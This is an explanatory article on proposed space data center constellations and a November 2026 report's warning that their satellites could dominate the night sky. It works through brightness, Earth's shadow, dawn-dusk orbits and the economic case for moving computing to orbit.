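# The warning that space data centers could obscure the night sky

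## What space data centers are and why they can be seen from the ground

In November 2026, David Sandalow of Columbia University and colleagues published a report on data centers in orbit for the Innovation for Cool Earth Forum (ICEF), an annual event that the Japanese government hosts. They warned that if such data centers multiply, the most noticeable lights in the sky could be "satellites, not stars" for much of the night, over much of the world. *Space data centers could end stargazing as we know it* (Novelly, 2026) reported the warning on 15 November. Ten days later, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites that US companies operate, authorized the rocket company SpaceX to launch up to one million data center satellites.

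### The parts of a space data center

A space data center is a satellite, or a fleet of satellites, carrying computers that run AI or other workloads in orbit. *Data Centers in Space* (2026), a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), counts data storage as well as processing. Some writers call it an "orbital data center" or "space-based data center". A fleet that one operator runs as a single system is called a constellation. ICEF's *Roadmap* deals with data centers in low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km above the ground, where a satellite takes from 90 minutes to just over two hours to circle the planet.

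The hardware in orbit so far is tiny. Starcloud-1, a satellite from the US startup Starcloud, reached orbit in November 2025 carrying an Nvidia H100, a processor built for AI work. O'Callaghan (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley is betting big on data centres in space*, compares the satellite to a small fridge. *The First Observations of Moonlit Satellites* (2026), an astronomy paper, still reports no AI data centers in orbit, which is reasonable if the term means something that could replace a building full of servers. Karen Howard of the GAO told Giella (2026), in *Data centers in space*, to expect machines of that class in the mid-2030s.

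A satellite of any size needs solar panels for power. A modern rack of AI servers on the ground draws about 100 kilowatts. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1,360 watts per square meter, so panels that convert a quarter of it into electricity would need to cover roughly 300 square meters, a bit more than a tennis court, to power one such rack.

Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat in the computers. On the ground, moving air or water carries the heat away. A vacuum has neither, so the satellite has to pump its heat into radiators, flat surfaces that give it off as infrared light. A radiator's output rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. At 27 °C, an ideal radiator sheds about 460 watts per square meter from each face, so our 100-kilowatt satellite needs about 110 square meters of panel radiating from both sides, and more to offset the heat the panel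 absorbs from the Sun and Earth. The GAO points out that space, though cold, does not cool computers efficiently. Pan (2026), in *The hype is real for space-based data centres. So are the challenges*, thinks heat may be the industry's biggest obstacle.

Finally, a space data center needs a connection to the ground. SpaceX expects its data center satellites to communicate by laser with Starlink, the company's existing constellation of internet satellites. If the lasers fail, a backup radio link would let operators track the spacecraft, check its condition and send it commands, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026).

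Of these parts, the panels and radiators matter most for visibility from the ground, because together they make the satellite large and flat. *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* (Boucher, 2026) shows an illustration of SpaceX's design, the AI1, with big solar arrays and a radiator at the center. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives the satellites' size as 70 to 75 meters, somewhat more than the wingspan of a Boeing 747. At a distance of 500 km, an object 75 meters across spans only about half an arcminute, half the size of the finest detail a good eye can make out. People on the ground would see a moving point of light, much as they see Jupiter as a point even though its disk has about the same apparent width.

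The radiators' infrared glow is invisible to the eye. The American Astronomical Society (AAS), the main professional body of US astronomers, has raised the concern that it may affect infrared telescopes.

### The proposed fleets

SpaceX calls its planned constellation Starmind. It filed its application on 30 January 2026, according to a public notice from the FCC (2026). The company asked for orbits between 500 and 2,000 km up, some tilted 30 degrees to the equator and others Sun-synchronous, a near-polar type that keeps a fixed orientation to the Sun. The authorization has conditions and covers only 500 to 1,002 km. GeekRadar counts six altitude bands within that range, two below 600 km and four starting at 686 km or higher.

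Starcloud and Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, have also announced plans for enormous fleets, though theirs would be much smaller than SpaceX's. Blue Origin calls its plan Project Sunrise.

| Company | Satellites proposed | Multiple of today's Starlink fleet | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (Starmind) | up to 1,000,000 | about 100 | Filed 30 January 2026; authorized 25 November 2026 for 500–1,002 km |
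| Starcloud | 88,000 | almost 9 | One small satellite in orbit since November 2025 |
| Blue Origin (Project Sunrise) | 51,600 | about 5 | Plan public by March 2026 |

The third column compares each proposal with Starlink, already the largest constellation, with somewhat over 10,000 satellites. Brogan (2026), in *FCC approves 1 million data centers in space*, writes that Starmind would outnumber Starlink "by nearly 10 to 1", but a million satellites would outnumber it by about 100 to 1. Anyone who has watched Starlink satellites cross the sky and uses Brogan's ratio to picture Starmind would underestimate its size by a factor of ten. The companies may build fewer satellites than they have filed for, since a filing sets a maximum and doesn't commit them to reaching it.

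### How astronomers measure brightness

Arguments about satellites and the night sky turn on a unit that runs backwards. Astronomers give brightness in magnitudes, and a lower number means a brighter object. The scale descends from an ancient Greek practice of sorting stars into classes, with the brightest in the first class and the faintest in the sixth. The modern version fixes the step exactly: a difference of five magnitudes is a factor of 100 in brightness, so one magnitude is the fifth root of 100, or about 2.5. For two objects of magnitudes m and n, with n the fainter, the ratio of their brightness is

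100^((n − m)/5)

Vega, one of the brightest stars of the northern summer, is close to magnitude 0. Under a very dark sky, most people can see stars down to about magnitude 6 or slightly fainter, so an object of magnitude 7 is just too faint for the naked eye. The formula gives a brightness ratio of 100^(7/5), or about 630, between magnitudes 0 and 7. A satellite as bright as Vega therefore appears about 630 times as bright as one just too faint to see.

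Size can be converted to magnitudes in the same way. *The First Observations of Moonlit Satellites* compares the most extreme proposed design, a solar array 4 km on a side, with an earlier generation of Starlink satellite. The array's 16 square kilometers are about 730,000 times the Starlink satellite's 22 square meters of array, a difference of 14.7 magnitudes if both reflect light equally well and at equal angles. Real satellites do not. At 500 km, the larger array would look about as wide as the full Moon, but nothing in the Starmind filing is close to that size.

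Satellites look fainter from farther away, because the light reaching the ground falls off with the square of the distance. A satellite directly overhead would be four times dimmer at 1,000 km than at 500 km, a difference of 1.5 magnitudes. At 2,000 km it would be three magnitudes fainter than at 500 km. However, a satellite in a higher orbit is also visible for more hours.

### Sunlight and Earth's shadow

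Satellites are visible from the ground only because their panels and bodies reflect sunlight, and they look bright only against a dark sky. After sunset, the ground and lower air fall into shadow while objects hundreds of kilometers up are still in full sun. A satellite crossing the evening sky often fades out partway, even when there are no clouds, because it has entered Earth's shadow.

A little geometry shows when that happens. Close to the planet, the shadow is very nearly a cylinder with Earth's own radius, R, which is about 6,371 km. Take an observer for whom the Sun has sunk to an angle a below the horizon, and a satellite straight overhead at height h. The satellite lies at a distance R + h from Earth's center and at a distance (R + h) cos a from the axis of the shadow. It catches the Sun as long as the second distance is greater than R. Rearranged, the condition is

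h > R(1/cos a − 1)

At sunset, a is zero, so the right-hand side is zero and a satellite at any height is in sunlight. As the Sun sinks, Earth's shadow rises. It reaches a satellite overhead at 550 km, a typical Starlink height, when the Sun is about 23 degrees below the horizon, and one at 2,000 km when the Sun is about 40 degrees below.

Astronomers treat the sky as fully dark once the Sun is 18 degrees below the horizon. With a at 18 degrees, the formula gives about 330 km, so any satellite overhead that is higher than that is still lit when true night begins. How long it stays lit depends on how steeply the Sun sets. At the equator, around the equinoxes, the Sun sinks vertically at 15 degrees an hour. At higher latitudes it sets at a slant and takes longer to reach the same depth below the horizon, and in summer, far enough from the equator, it never gets that low.

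| Altitude | Sun's angle below the horizon when an overhead satellite goes dark | Time after sunset, equator, equinox | Time after sunset, latitude 45°, equinox | Latitude beyond which an overhead satellite stays lit all night at midsummer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 km | 22° | 1 h 30 min | 2 h 10 min | 45° |
| 550 km | 23° | 1 h 30 min | 2 h 15 min | 44° |
| 1,002 km | 30° | 2 h | 3 h | 36° |
| 2,000 km | 40° | 2 h 40 min | 4 h 25 min | 26° |

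The last column shows the reason for much of the concern about altitude. At the top of the range that SpaceX first requested, a satellite overhead on a midsummer night would never go dark for anyone in Europe, or for nearly anyone in the continental United States. At the authorized ceiling of 1,002 km, this would be true only north of a line near the southern tip of Spain. GeekRadar reports that the AAS objects that larger spacecraft in higher orbits could stay bright for longer. The calculation supports the part of that objection about altitude.

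These figures are for satellites straight overhead. A satellite low in the west after sunset is farther toward the Sun than the observer is, so it stays sunlit after satellites overhead have entered Earth's shadow. The limit is greatest for a satellite right on the sunward horizon, which can stay sunlit until the Sun is twice as far below the observer's horizon, or 44 degrees for an altitude of 500 km.

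The Moon can light a satellite even inside Earth's shadow. The full Moon gives about 400,000 times less light than the Sun, a drop of 14 magnitudes, so a satellite of ordinary size reflects very little of it. But the 4 km array's area makes it 14.7 magnitudes brighter, which slightly more than offsets the loss. *The First Observations of Moonlit Satellites* therefore estimates that such an array under moonlight would be about as bright as a Starlink satellite in full sun, but could shine in the middle of the night.

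### Why dawn-dusk orbits keep satellites in view

The main argument for putting data centers in orbit, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), is the cost of energy, because solar panels in the right orbits get stronger and steadier sunlight than on the ground. But a satellite at 550 km whose path runs from the noon side of the planet to the midnight side spends about 36 of every 96 minutes in Earth's shadow, so computers meant to run around the clock would need heavy batteries.

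The right orbit for this purpose follows the terminator, the line around the globe that divides day from night. It is called a dawn-dusk orbit because a satellite there passes over places where the Sun is rising or setting. The Sun stays off to one side of the satellite throughout its orbit. Left alone, the orbit's plane would keep a fixed direction among the stars while Earth travels around the Sun. The orbit would therefore drift away from the terminator, and after three months it would run from noon to midnight.

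Earth's shape supplies the cure. The planet bulges at the equator, and the pull of the bulge slowly swivels the plane of any tilted orbit. *Rings in the Sky* (2026), an astronomy paper on data center fleets, gives the tilt at which the plane turns exactly once a year and so keeps pace with the Sun. In slightly simplified symbols,

cos i = −(2p/3Jn)(r/R)²

where i is the tilt of the orbit to the equator, p the required rate of swivel (one turn a year), n the rate at which the satellite circles Earth, r the radius of its orbit, R the radius of Earth at the equator and J a number, about 0.00108, that measures the bulge. At 500 km the answer is 97.4 degrees and at 1,002 km it is 99.5. An orbit over the poles would be 90 degrees, so these lean a little past them. Every orbit with this property is Sun-synchronous; a dawn-dusk orbit is the one whose satellites cross the equator at about 6 a.m. and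 6 p.m. local time.

A dawn-dusk orbit does not always keep a satellite in constant sunlight. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) describes the satellites as always sunlit, while *Rings in the Sky* says, more precisely, that this depends on the details of the orbit. Because Earth's axis is tilted, the line between day and night swings more than 23 degrees either way over the year, and the orbit cannot follow it. Below roughly 1,400 km, which includes every altitude the FCC has authorized for Starmind, a dawn-dusk satellite therefore passes through Earth's shadow during some weeks around one of the solstices. At 500 km, the longest passages last a little over 20 minutes. The satellite is in continuous sunlight for the rest of the year.

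A dawn-dusk orbit keeps a satellite's solar panels in sunlight, but it also increases the share of each orbit during which the satellite can be seen from the ground. An observer in darkness can see a satellite shining only when it is sunlit and above the horizon. At an altitude of 550 km, a satellite can meet both conditions only within about 23 degrees of the terminator. Farther into the night side, it is in Earth's shadow, and farther into the day side, it is below the horizon everywhere the Sun has set. A satellite on a noon-to-midnight path crosses this zone twice per orbit and spends about 24 of every 96 minutes there, while a dawn-dusk satellite stays in it continuously for most of the year.

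From the ground, the fleet would form a broad band running from due north to due south. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* describes a band at the low end of the range as overhead at sunset, then sinking toward the western horizon over the next 90 minutes, with its satellites lit the entire time. Before dawn, the sequence runs in reverse. The 90 minutes come from the same right triangle as the shadow rule, so the angles and times in the table above also give the band's setting time, to within a few degrees. At latitude 45° around the equinoxes, a band at 1,000 km would be up for about three hours after sunset and three before sunrise, half of a twelve-hour night. At high latitudes, it would not set.

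Simulations for the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, a survey telescope in Chile that photographs very wide areas of sky, show the same pattern. *The Impact of Orbital Data Centers on the NSF-DOE Vera C. Rubin* (2026) reports that Sun-synchronous satellites make up a disproportionate share of those the telescope would detect, because satellites in less tilted orbits spend more of the night in Earth's shadow. More satellites are visible, and bright reflections are more likely, during twilight and the hours next to it. The part of the sky the band occupies shifts with the seasons.

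Near the equator, a low band of data centers would not be visible in the middle of the night. At an altitude of 500 km, it would disappear an hour and a half after sunset and reappear an hour and a half before sunrise. Most people, however, stargaze in the evening.

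## What the November 2026 report says

Sandalow and colleagues published their warning about the night sky in the *Space-Based Data Centers Roadmap*, the 2026 edition of ICEF's annual roadmap series. Each roadmap draws on industry, universities and government to describe how a promising technology could help the world move to cleaner power.

The report's subject follows from ICEF's 2025 roadmap, which covered the electricity use, greenhouse gas emissions and water use of data centers on the ground, with a short piece on local opposition. A data center in orbit would generate its own electricity and occupy no one's land, so moving data centers to space looks like a way around several of those problems.

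Sandalow, the lead author, works on energy policy at Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy. Columbia Climate School's event announcement, *AI Data Centers*, invited the public to hear about "a major new report" on space data centers from its lead authors on 20 October. The report was almost certainly this one. Sandalow's fellow speakers were Alexis Abramson, the school's dean; Nobuo Tanaka, a former head of the International Energy Agency; and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. The school did not say which of the three, if any, were authors.

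### Proceeding with caution

About half of the roadmap concerns whether space data centers can work. After an introduction, its chapters cover power, cooling, radiation protection, launch capacity and vulnerability to attack. Four more cover the harm a large fleet might do to the night sky, other spacecraft, the ozone layer and the climate. The last two deal with law and governance, and include a comparison with the safety regulation of driverless cars.

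ICEF says orbital data centers were once considered "largely a science-fiction concept" but that companies are now planning significant investments in them. It lists relief for power grids, land and water among the roadmap's subjects. Quilty Space, a market research firm, told Novelly that investments tied to orbital data centers came to about $197 million in 2025 and had already reached $1.11 billion by mid-November 2026. Companies in at least a dozen countries are active in the field, according to Columbia Climate School, though most of the activity is in the United States.

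The report's central advice is that "companies and policymakers should proceed with great caution", which could be read strictly or loosely. Novelly's strict summary is that governments and companies should wait to put data centers in orbit until the "risks and impacts are better understood and well managed". Taken literally, that would rule out even test satellites, which are one of the few ways to learn about the risks.

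"If this is going to happen, it should happen slowly and with care," Sandalow told Novelly. He objected to "launching lots and lots of these things and, kind of, seeing what happens". His position would allow a handful of test satellites but not a rush to fill the orbits. He also spoke of "unknown unknowns", meaning effects that nobody has yet thought to study. A regulator can't use these to set a limit on the number of satellites, but they are a reason to build up gradually, because a company that finds a problem after launching a few hundred can change the design before it launches the rest.

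The danger of attack comes mainly from possible military use. Novelly reports that space data centers could become targets in a future conflict in space if the US military adopts them. The roadmap groups this danger with power and cooling, as something that could stop the technology from working. A satellite follows a predictable path and has nothing to hide behind, and if a missile breaks it apart, the fragments also threaten every other spacecraft near its orbit, including civilian ones. Spreading the computing over thousands of satellites would force an attacker to destroy many of them to knock out the service, but it would also put more satellites in the path of the fragments.

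### "Satellites, not stars"

In its best-known sentence, the roadmap warns that satellites could be the "most visible points of light in the sky" for "much of the night in much of the world". Novelly notes that astronomers had already raised similar worries, and links to the AAS's comments on Starcloud's plan.

The sentence is ambiguous, partly because Novelly's quotation begins just after the word "the". It could mean that the brightest lights in the sky would be satellites, or that most of the lights people can see would be satellites. Only about 15 stars in the sky are brighter than magnitude 1, and about half of them are above the horizon at any moment, so a few dozen satellites as bright as Vega would be enough for the first reading to be true. For satellites to outnumber the visible stars, thousands of them would have to be visible at once.

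"Much of the night" is a fair description for most of Europe and the northern United States, but slightly overstated for the tropics. Around the equinoxes, a dawn-dusk band at 1,000 km would be up for half the night at latitude 45° and about a third of it at the equator. But the report was finished before the FCC capped Starmind at 1,002 km. At SpaceX's original ceiling of 2,000 km, the band would be up for nearly three quarters of the night at latitude 45° and more than 40 percent of it at the equator.

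The astronomer John Barentine goes further. In Sky & Telescope's *SpaceX Aims to Launch 1 Million AI Data Center Satellites*, he says that SpaceX's satellites "would be visible probably all night long" over much of the Earth for much of the year. He was talking about the full million, in high orbits, and added that SpaceX had not released enough technical detail to calculate exactly how bright they would be. Their size was also uncertain. Sky & Telescope mentions a possible width of 170 meters, more than twice the 70 to 75 meters that Szondy gives. A satellite of that width and the same shape would have between five and six times the area and would look almost two magnitudes brighter.

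### From the roadmap to the headlines

Novelly's article in the news outlet Axios opens with a stronger claim, in Novelly's own words, that space data centers could make it "nearly impossible for humans to stargaze". The roadmap describes a sky in which satellites are more prominent than stars. Under that description, the stars could still be visible.

The claim became stronger again in Novinky.cz's *Datová centra ve vesmíru by mohla znemožnit pozorování hvězd, obávají se astronomové* (2026), a Czech news story based on the Axios article. Its headline dropped "nearly" and presented the claim as a fear of astronomers, though the opening lines kept "nearly". A reader who saw only the headline would think astronomers had warned that stargazing could become impossible, when the phrase came from a journalist summarizing a report whose lead author works on energy policy.

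The numbers also differ between sources. Novelly refers to "tens of thousands of AI computers" in orbit, and Novinky.cz repeats the figure. That would fit Starcloud's plan or Blue Origin's, but the three largest proposals total about 1.14 million satellites. Columbia Climate School also gives a figure of more than a million if companies carry out all the current proposals. The roadmap's sentence, as Novelly reports it, includes no number, only the condition that space data centers "proliferate".

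A rough calculation shows what sort of fleet would make satellites outnumber stars. Suppose a fleet spaces its satellites evenly around a dawn-dusk band at height h, directly above the line between day and night. When the Sun is an angle a below the horizon, an observer can see the stretch of the band that extends an angle x to either side of its nearest point, where

cos x = R/((R + h) cos a)

and R is again Earth's radius. The share of the fleet above the horizon is x/180°. For a band at 1,000 km at the start of true night, when a is 18 degrees, x comes to about 25 degrees and the share to about 14 percent. Around 5,000 stars in the whole sky are brighter than magnitude 6, so about 2,500 are above the horizon at once.

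| Satellites in the band | Above the horizon at the start of true night | Satellites per naked-eye star |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2,700 | 1 |
| 51,600 (size of Project Sunrise) | 7,100 | 3 |
| 88,000 (size of Starcloud's fleet) | 12,000 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 (size of Starmind) | 137,000 | 55 |

These figures are for satellites above the horizon, including those too faint to see. Even the nearest would be about 2,400 km away by then, and would look almost two magnitudes fainter than if it were overhead and equally well lit. A satellite would therefore have to be about magnitude 4 or brighter when overhead to be visible at that distance. The figures in the last row are also too high, because SpaceX does not plan to put all its satellites in dawn-dusk orbits.

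So the roadmap's sentence does not depend on SpaceX launching a million satellites. Even on the stricter reading, about 20,000 could be enough at nightfall if people could see them. The most dramatic published figures do require close to a million. Scientific American reports modeling by the astronomer Aaron Boley and colleagues in which, in the most extreme case, satellites outnumber visible stars by 100 to 1 if operators don't try to reduce their brightness. Under a dark sky, that means about 250,000 satellites visible at once, more than Starcloud and Blue Origin together propose to launch.

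"Nearly impossible" is hard to justify for a fleet of tens of thousands of satellites. At the start of true night, the highest satellites in the band would be only 16 degrees above the western horizon, about one and a half hand-widths at arm's length, and the rest of the sky would be clear of them. Their light would not hide the stars either. If 12,000 satellites of magnitude 6 were above the horizon, their light, spread evenly over the sky, would brighten a naturally dark sky by about a tenth. A full Moon makes it more than 20 times brighter, and people can still see a few hundred stars.

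A million satellites could come much closer to justifying the phrase. With 137,000 of them above the horizon at magnitude 3, the same calculation gives a sky about as bright as one with a full Moon. Even with far fewer satellites, a stargazer would have to pick out a constellation's stars from among many moving lights. Barentine thinks a fleet of a million "would really endanger the hobby".

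## The case for putting data centers in orbit

The companies planning these fleets mainly point to the problems of running data centers on the ground. Via Satellite's *Are Orbital Data Centers the Next Frontier of AI Infrastructure?* (2026) cites a forecast that data centers could use up to 12 percent of US electricity by 2028, and describes communities from Virginia to Amsterdam objecting to how much land, power and water the largest sites use. Satellites would not draw on these resources, except when they are built and launched. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), its reply to critics at the FCC, calls orbit "the most environmentally responsible choice" for meeting the demand for AI.

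### More energy from each panel

Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, in *How data centres in space sustainably enable the AI revolution*, claims that a solar array in orbit can generate more than five times as much energy as the same array on Earth. The typical US solar farm produces 24 percent of what it would if it ran at full power all year, because of night, clouds and a low Sun. In a dawn-dusk orbit, Johnston expects more than 95 percent. Sunlight above the atmosphere is also stronger, which raises peak output by about 40 percent. Together these give

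(0.95/0.24) × 1.4 ≈ 5.5

Forethought arrives at three to five times, comparing the orbital panel with one at a good site on the ground.

Both estimates are for dawn-dusk orbits, and SpaceX doesn't plan to put its whole fleet there. In a letter to the FCC in May, SpaceX (2026) listed slots for about 599,000 satellites in Sun-synchronous orbits and about as many in orbits tilted roughly 30 degrees to the equator, but capped the total at a million. A full fleet would have at least 400,000 satellites in the tilted orbits. These satellites would pass through Earth's shadow on every orbit and be in sunlight 63 to 82 percent of the time, depending on altitude and season. With sunlight two thirds of the time, Johnston's calculation gives a bit under four instead of 5.5. The satellites would also need batteries, or have to stop computing for up to 36 minutes per orbit.

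Google researchers concluded in November 2025 that a fivefold gain in energy could cover launch costs if launch prices fell to about $200 per kilogram, according to Wikipedia's *Space-based data center*.

### No wait for a grid connection

A satellite generates its own power, so its owner doesn't have to wait for a utility. Johnston writes that gigawatt-scale data centers on the ground, and the energy projects to supply them, can take a decade or more because of planning, rights-of-way and environmental reviews. The FCC authorized SpaceX's Starmind ten months after the company applied, which supports the argument that permits come faster for orbit.

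Johnston also thinks a company could conceivably launch a 5-gigawatt data center in two to three months. This would take far more launches than anyone makes today. SpaceX says its satellite has a mass of three metric tons. If each satellite ran a single 100-kilowatt rack, 5 gigawatts would require 50,000 satellites with a total mass of 150,000 tons. A rocket that lifts 100 tons would need 1,500 flights to launch them, or about 17 a day for three months. SpaceX made 165 orbital flights in 2025, Giella reports. Lighter satellites would require fewer flights, but still far more than the current rate.

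Starcloud has a more immediate problem because it owns no rockets. It raised $250 million in August, but Dina (2026), in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*, says the hard part will be booking launches once SpaceX retires its Falcon 9 rocket in 2028. The company may avoid waiting for a grid connection but still have to wait for a launch.

### No cooling water and little land

A 40-megawatt cluster on the ground can consume more than a million tons of water a year for cooling, according to Johnston. That figure is high, since removing 40 megawatts of heat entirely by evaporation takes about half a million tons a year. Cooling towers also drain off some water to stop minerals from building up, so a site that relies on evaporation might reach a million. Many data centers recirculate their coolant and use much less water, but often need more electricity.

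A data center in orbit would instead shed its heat through a large radiator, whose weight determines how practical the idea is. Forethought thinks cooling is an easier problem than people commonly assume. Radiators on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts per kilogram, so a 100-kilowatt rack would need nearly eight tons of them. Forethought estimates that carbon fiber panels with special coatings could shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, which would cut the weight to between 280 and 590 kilograms. Nobody has deployed such a radiator at the necessary scale.

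SpaceX's figures suggest that cooling tightly constrains the design. Each satellite has a total area of 800 square meters, including 100 for the body and radiator. At 27 °C, an ideal radiator of 100 square meters sheds about 92 kilowatts from its two faces. If the other 700 square meters are solar panels that convert a quarter of the sunlight, they generate almost 240 kilowatts. The company would have to run the radiators much hotter, use less efficient panels, or both.

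A data center's power supply usually takes up far more land than the data center itself. A 1-gigawatt data center running entirely on solar power would emit little carbon dioxide but would need about 4 gigawatts of panels, which might cover 100 square kilometers. One running on gas would need much less land but would emit a lot of carbon dioxide. SpaceX claims that orbital data centers would save both land and emissions, but replacing either kind of ground data center would mainly save one or the other.

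One of SpaceX's rivals makes a similar case in an FCC filing quoted by Technology Magazine (2026), promising less demand on "land, water supplies and electrical grids".

### No neighbors to object

More Americans oppose having an AI data center built nearby than a nuclear power plant. In a Gallup poll in early March 2026, 71 percent of respondents opposed building AI data centers in their area, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas*. For a nuclear plant, 53 percent were opposed.

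The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* puts opposition to local data centers at 61 percent, up 12 points since February and March. That implies opposition was about 49 percent around the time Gallup found 71 percent, so the level probably depends on how pollsters ask the question. New York and Texas have paused permits for large data centers.

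Technology leaders are pitching orbit as a way around this backlash, writes Tokos (2026) in *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk*, and SpaceX relied on the idea when it sold shares to the public. Satellites would spare neighbors the noise, the strain on water supplies and the higher electricity bills. But counties, which can refuse a building, have no say over satellites, and these would pass over people who have never lived near a data center. Some of those people object too. SpaceX acknowledged that the public had sent the FCC a large number of comments on Starmind.

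### Which work could move

Data centers in orbit would ease the strain on Earth only by taking over computing that can be done in space. Brandon Karpf of NTT, a Japanese company that runs many data centers on Earth, told Via Satellite that most kinds can't be moved there. Training a large AI model means passing data constantly among thousands of chips. Nvidia links each chip in a training cluster at about 7.2 terabits per second, while the best laser links between satellites carry about 0.1 terabits per second and the next generation may carry 0.4. Karpf sees a business only in "sovereign cloud", which lets governments keep data out of other countries' legal reach.

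Stephen Eisele of Lonestar, a company that stores data off the planet, expects data storage to move to orbit first. Storage accounts for less than 15 percent of a typical data center's power, so moving it would do little to relieve the grid. Using a trained model to answer users' questions is more promising, because one satellite could hold all the chips a request needs. Karpf doubts that customers would accept the delay. SpaceX seems to expect to do this kind of work, since its May letter mentions sending AI results down to users.

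Governments may have reasons to pay for orbital computing even if it costs more. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from the University of Virginia, argues that the strategic value of orbital computing may outweigh its cost, partly because it would give national security work physically separate infrastructure.

### What has flown

Starcloud-1 is the best-known demonstration. Starcloud says that in December 2025 the satellite became the first to run a version of Google's Gemini in space and the first spacecraft to train a large language model. Parameter's *Nvidia Chip Powers Breakthrough Space AI Training Mission* identifies the Google model as Gemma, from Google's family of smaller, openly available models. Starcloud trained NanoGPT, a small program used for teaching, on Shakespeare. On the ground, a single chip can do a small version of that job in minutes.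 The test showed that a powerful commercial chip can work in orbit, but the chip, an Nvidia H100, draws at most about 700 watts, less than a hundredth of what a modern rack uses.

Starcloud planned to follow it in October 2026 with Starcloud-2, a satellite carrying several H100s and Nvidia's newer Blackwell hardware. The company also wanted the satellite to mine Bitcoin. As of early December, it was unclear whether Starcloud-2 had flown. Starcloud has also booked a trip to lunar orbit for a prototype in 2028 (Boyle, 2026, *Starcloud’s AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit*).

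China has 12 satellites of its Three-Body Computing Constellation in orbit. Planet, a US company that photographs Earth's land every day, flies Nvidia chips on some of its satellites, and the European firm Edge Aerospace tested a small computer in orbit in March. Much of this hardware processes data that satellites collect, so the satellites don't have to send all of it to the ground. This replaces very little of what data centers do on Earth. Google is paying for a test on Planet's satellites in early 2027.

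SpaceX had not flown a Starmind satellite by early December. *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* (Jewett, 2026) reports that SpaceX's finance chief expects the first in 2027, and that on 1 December Nvidia unveiled a version of its Vera Rubin AI hardware that it had redesigned for space with SpaceX. SpaceX has been more cautious with investors than in its filings. Via Satellite's *Space Is Coming for Silicon* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the company warned investors the plans are unproven and may never be commercially viable.

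### What the companies say about the night sky

In its January application, SpaceX promised "industry-leading brightness mitigation" and offered to explore how astronomers could use the fleet's AI tools. GeekWire reported that the company did not explain in detail how it would protect the view of the night sky. Elon Musk, the company's founder, argued on X that the satellites would be too far apart for one to be easily visible from the next.

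SpaceX's later filing doesn't fit that description. In the May configuration, the Sun-synchronous planes near 1,000 km hold up to 5,770 satellites each. Spaced evenly, they would be about 8 km apart, and seen from that distance, a satellite 70 meters long could look almost as long as the full Moon is wide. In the tilted orbits, neighbors in the same plane would be more than 100 km apart. The distance between satellites matters more for collisions than for stargazing, because someone on the ground sees all the satellites above the horizon at once, however far apart they are.

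In its March reply to the FCC, SpaceX set a target of keeping its working satellites fainter than magnitude 7, just beyond what most people can see, and said it was designing them for this from the start. It had begun working with the National Science Foundation, NASA and the Rubin Observatory. It also promised to help develop guidelines for the satellites' infrared glow, which has no widely accepted standard.

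Magnitude 7 is only a goal, though, and SpaceX argued in the same document that the FCC has no authority to regulate brightness. The goal also covers only "operational" brightness, which excludes satellites still climbing to their final orbits. SpaceX says the climb takes 15 to 17 days. If satellites lasted five years, almost 9,000 satellites in a fleet of a million would be climbing at any given time.

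Starcloud and Blue Origin appear to have said much less. In the article on the benefits of space data centers, Johnston discusses debris and radiation as challenges but not the night sky. Blue Origin commented on SpaceX's application, but the request SpaceX describes in its reply was for the license to state that it gave SpaceX no exclusive right to orbits.

### The sky against the grid

Twelve percent of US electricity averages roughly 60 gigawatts. At 100 kilowatts each, about 600,000 satellites could carry that entire load, and a full Starmind could carry more. That would greatly benefit a town facing higher electricity bills or a water shortage, and someone who rarely looks at the stars might gladly accept a busier sky in return.

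The trade looks worse for smaller fleets, because the sky could change noticeably long before the grid got much relief. About 20,000 satellites in a dawn-dusk band could match the number of naked-eye stars at nightfall, if they were bright enough to see. They would supply 2 gigawatts of computing, around 3 percent of the 60 gigawatts.

Darker satellites would change this trade-off more than anything else. If SpaceX kept every satellite fainter than magnitude 7, people on the ground could get most of the benefit without losing their view of the stars, and the satellites would interfere mainly with telescopes.

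The relief also depends on companies building data centers in orbit instead of on the ground, and they may do both. In its FCC filing, which Giella quotes, Blue Origin calls space data centers "a complement to terrestrial infrastructure". If demand for AI keeps growing fast enough to fill every data center companies can build, those in orbit would add to the computing on Earth without replacing much of it. Towns would still have the data centers they objected to, and there would be more satellites in the sky.

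## How many satellites are likely to be launched

Five US companies have asked to launch a total of about 1.26 million space data centers. Besides SpaceX, Starcloud and Blue Origin, a company called Orbital has filed for 100,000 satellites, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Orbital Seeks FCC Approval for 100,000 Satellite Data Center Constellation*, and the startup Cowboy Space has filed for 20,000. About 19,000 satellites of all kinds are now in orbit, according to Giella.

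### Filings and fleets

Caleb Henry of Quilty Space thinks companies file for more satellites than they will deploy. Experts at a July webinar gave the same warning about SpaceX's and Blue Origin's numbers, according to S&P Global's *New space economy drives orbital data center push* (2026).

The licensing system rewards large requests. A company can build fewer satellites than it requested, but to build more it has to apply again and face another round of objections. Filing early can also give a company priority over later applicants in using radio frequencies, though this matters less for satellites that communicate mainly by laser, as SpaceX's would. The FCC normally sets deadlines for launching a fleet, but the main penalty for missing them is losing the right to satellites the company hasn't built.

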